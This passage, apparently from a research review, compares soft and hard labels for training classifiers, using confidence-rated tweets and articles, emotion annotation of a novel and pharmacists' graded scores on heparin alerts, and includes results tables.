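The second row works much like Pavlovic and colleagues' control, since it uses the confidence ratings only to choose a better hard label. On the tweets, the better hard label accounted for 2.9 points of the 5.0-point improvement. Making the label soft added 0.6, using the second choice added 0.8, and correcting for annotators' records added 0.7. On the articles, the better hard label added 1.9 points and making it soft added 2.1. Much of the F1 gain from the ratings therefore didn't require soft labels.

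The second choice was useful only together with a confidence rating. When the researchers ignored the ratings and gave every first choice a probability of 70%, adding second choices lowered F1 on the tweets from 71.0 to 70.7. The correction, which treats annotators as more reliable if they usually agree with colleagues, did worse than the plain soft label on the articles. Wu and colleagues think too few annotators had labelled the same articles to estimate anyone's reliability, especially with ten topics and a finer confidence scale.

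Soft labels also helped when the researchers trained only on items from the high-agreement set. F1 rose from 66.9 to 68.7 on the tweets and from 65.2 to 67.7 on the articles. Disagreement can't explain much of these gains, so they may come from the small doubts of annotators who agreed, or from lower confidence during training.

These differences are uncertain. Wu and colleagues report high variance across their five cross-validation folds, and they had picked the confidence scale that gave the best classifiers. Label smoothing lowered F1 on the tweets by 4.3 points, a surprisingly large loss for such a mild change, which suggests that chance moves these scores by several points. The calibration results on the tweets are more convincing, with an ECE of 0.107 for soft labels and 0.167 for smoothing. On the articles, smoothing did exactly as well as soft labels.

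Ohman and Koufakou (2026) conclude in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* that hard labels may give the best F1, while soft labels produce predictions that better reflect how much the annotators varied. Three annotators marked up to three emotions in each of 1,677 sentences of *The Old Man and the Sea* and rated each emotion's intensity from 0 to 10. The hard labels include every emotion that any annotator chose, so they differ from a majority vote. The intensity ratings are not probabilities, since an annotator can be certain that a sentence expresses mild sadness.

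The treatment of blanks can matter a lot with three annotators, as it did for Ohman and Koufakou. One of their annotators labelled only 184 sentences. When the researchers counted the blanks as "no emotion", this annotator's F1 agreement with the other two was about 0.08. On the sentences the annotator had labelled, it was between 0.38 and 0.40, so the researchers treated the blanks as missing answers.

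### Pharmacists' scores for patient alerts

Graded answers should help most when only one expert can label each item. *Learning classification models with soft-label information* (Nguyen, Valizadegan and Hauskrecht, 2014) tested this on alerts for an immune reaction to the blood thinner heparin that can cause blood clots and death if doctors miss it. Nguyen's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Learning with Soft Label Information and Multiple Annotators* (2014), gives detailed results for the same 377 cases.

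Three clinical pharmacists independently reviewed every case, all drawn from heart surgery patients' records. They rated the strength of the evidence for a risk of the reaction from 0 to 100, and said whether they strongly disagreed, weakly disagreed, weakly agreed or strongly agreed with an alert. Either kind of agreement counted as a "yes". Nguyen trained a separate model on each pharmacist's answers and tested it on the same pharmacist's yes-or-no labels for other cases, so each model used labels from only one annotator per item.

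The most direct way to use the scores is to fit a model to them. If $x_i$ lists the 50 measurements for case i and $p_i$ is the score divided by 100, linear regression finds the weights w that minimize the average of $(w \cdot x_i - p_i)^2$. This treats every score as accurate, even when a pharmacist habitually scores too high or too low.

Nguyen's alternative keeps the yes-or-no labels and uses the scores only to put cases in order. It minimises

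$$Q(w) + B\sum_i \eta_i + C\sum_{i,j} \xi_{ij}$$

where Q discourages large weights, $\eta_i$ is a penalty for putting case i on the wrong side of the yes-or-no boundary, and $\xi_{ij}$ is a penalty for ranking a pair of cases in the wrong order. B and C set the importance of the two kinds of mistake. For every pair in which the pharmacist scored case i above case j, the model should satisfy

$$w \cdot (x_i - x_j) \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}$$

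If a pharmacist scores three patients 20, 50 and 80 when 10, 30 and 60 would be right, regression learns three wrong numbers, but all three pairs are still in the right order. Ranking therefore removes errors that stretch or shift the scale, but not random errors that swap two patients with similar scores. Another version sorts the scores into five bins and compares each patient only with the boundaries between bins, which reduces the computation for 250 patients from 31,125 pairs to at most 1,000 comparisons.

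The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) in percent. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 50. Each cell shows the AUC with 40 training cases, then with 250. Both ranking rows use all pairs of cases with different answers.

| Training information | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 68.9 / 78.3 | 56.6 / 81.1 | 70.3 / 79.0 |
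| Regression on the scores | 60.0 / 70.1 | 58.9 / 72.9 | 53.7 / 58.6 |
| Labels and ranking by score | 75.9 / 80.8 | 67.7 / 81.6 | 71.8 / 80.8 |
| Labels and ranking by the four-step answer | 78.7 / 80.7 | 73.8 / 83.9 | 76.5 / 81.9 |

With 250 cases, regression on the scores did much worse than yes-or-no labels for all three experts. With fewer cases the results were mixed, though regression usually did slightly better for expert 2 up to about 120 cases. Ranking helped most with few cases, and by 250 cases its advantage over yes-or-no labels had shrunk to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. For expert 1, a model trained on 40 cases with four-step answers did as well as one trained on 250 with yes-or-no labels.

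Nguyen blames the failure of regression on inconsistent scores. Expert 3 gave an average of 48 to patients for whom the pharmacist accepted an alert and 39 to the others, so the scores barely separated the two groups. For expert 1, the averages were 51 and 14. However, these scores may not be mistakes, because a pharmacist can sensibly accept an alert for a patient whose risk is below 50% when overlooking the reaction could be fatal. In that case the score measures only the risk, while the decision to accept an alert also depends on the harm of missing a reaction, so a model fitted only to the scores will predict the decisions badly.

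The comparison also changes both the learning method and the labels, since the ranking methods used the yes-or-no labels and regression learned only from the scores. In a separate experiment, Nguyen showed that noise alone can reverse the result. On a public dataset about concrete, with artificial soft labels based on a measured outcome, regression did better than training on yes-or-no labels under weak and moderate random noise but worse under strong noise. Ranking did best at all three levels. The experiment did not test the shared biases that psychologists find in people's probabilities.

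In *Learning with Confidence*, De Vries and Thierens (2025) tested four kinds of miscalibration known from human annotators, along with ordinary noise, on synthetic tabular data. Methods that learned from soft labels did better than hard-label methods in most settings. On a real dataset with confidence scores, the soft-label methods predicted labels only as well as the hard-label methods, but their confidence estimates were more accurate. Nguyen's experiment can't show whether soft labels improve confidence estimates in this way, because AUC depends only on the order of the cases. A hospital that wanted to display a patient's risk as a percentage would first have to calibrate the ranking model's output.

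Hauskrecht's group kept looking for answer formats that tolerate human error. Xue and Hauskrecht's *Learning of Classification Models from Noisy Soft-Labels* presents another method that needs fewer labelled cases. Their *Active Learning of Classification Models with Likert-Scale Feedback* replaces probabilities with a short agreement scale and lets the algorithm choose which cases to ask about. In Nguyen's earlier tests, graded answers on randomly chosen cases helped more than yes-or-no answers on carefully chosen ones.

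### The cost of asking an expert

According to the group's project page, *Cost-effective labeling of data*, the additional answer typically costs little compared with the original label. This is plausible for patient records, because the pharmacist has to read the record before answering either question. With small photographs, the additional answer takes most of the time, since filling in the CIFAR-10S form took many times longer than looking at an image and clicking on a label. Graded answers are therefore more economical when examining the item takes most of the annotator's time.

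Some projects instead collect opinions from several experts. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* describes a system that marks cancer patterns in tissue images. Its developers turned different pathologists' markings into a vote distribution for each pixel, and report better performance than with majority labels. This method requires several pathologists per image. *Capturing expert uncertainty* measured how reliably experts classified earthquake signals at volcanoes, and argues for probabilistic labels on that basis.

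### Annotators, controls and gains compared

The next table summarizes the main experiments. Gains are measured differently across rows, so their sizes are comparable only within a row. Each figure is the gain over the hard labels named in the same row, except in the row for photographs.

| Data | Answers per item | Controls | Gain from graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10S) | about 6 | uniform labels, label smoothing | no clear gain over smoothing |
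| Digits, disputed images | about 6 | hard label with the same top category | 0.9 to 6.3 points of accuracy; KL divergence 33% to 60% lower |
| Vaccine tweets | 1 to 3 | confidence-weighted hard label, label smoothing | 0.6 to 2.1 points of F1 |
| Debunking articles | 1 to 6 | confidence-weighted hard label, label smoothing | 1.4 to 2.1 points of F1 |
| Patient alerts, 40 cases | 1 | the same expert's yes-or-no labels | 1.5 to 17.2 points of AUC with ranking |
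| Patient alerts, 250 cases | 1 | the same expert's yes-or-no labels | 0.5 to 2.9 points of AUC with ranking |

The number of annotators per item doesn't predict the gain. The largest gain came from a single expert's answers when the model trained on 40 cases, but the same expert's answers helped far less when it trained on 250. Only Wu and colleagues controlled for both a better hard label and lower confidence, and they found the smallest accuracy gains of the three studies that didn't use photographs. Their test items were also the clearest, so soft labels had less to add.

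Exact numbers were less useful than the effort of giving them might suggest. With 40 cases, four-step answers beat 0–100 scores for all three pharmacists, by 2.8 to 6.1 points. Changing the value of "unsure" had almost no effect on the digits, and equal weights for the top two categories did about as well as stated probabilities on CIFAR-10S. The tweets are only a partial exception, because the confidence ratings that improved F1 and calibration there used a five-point scale.
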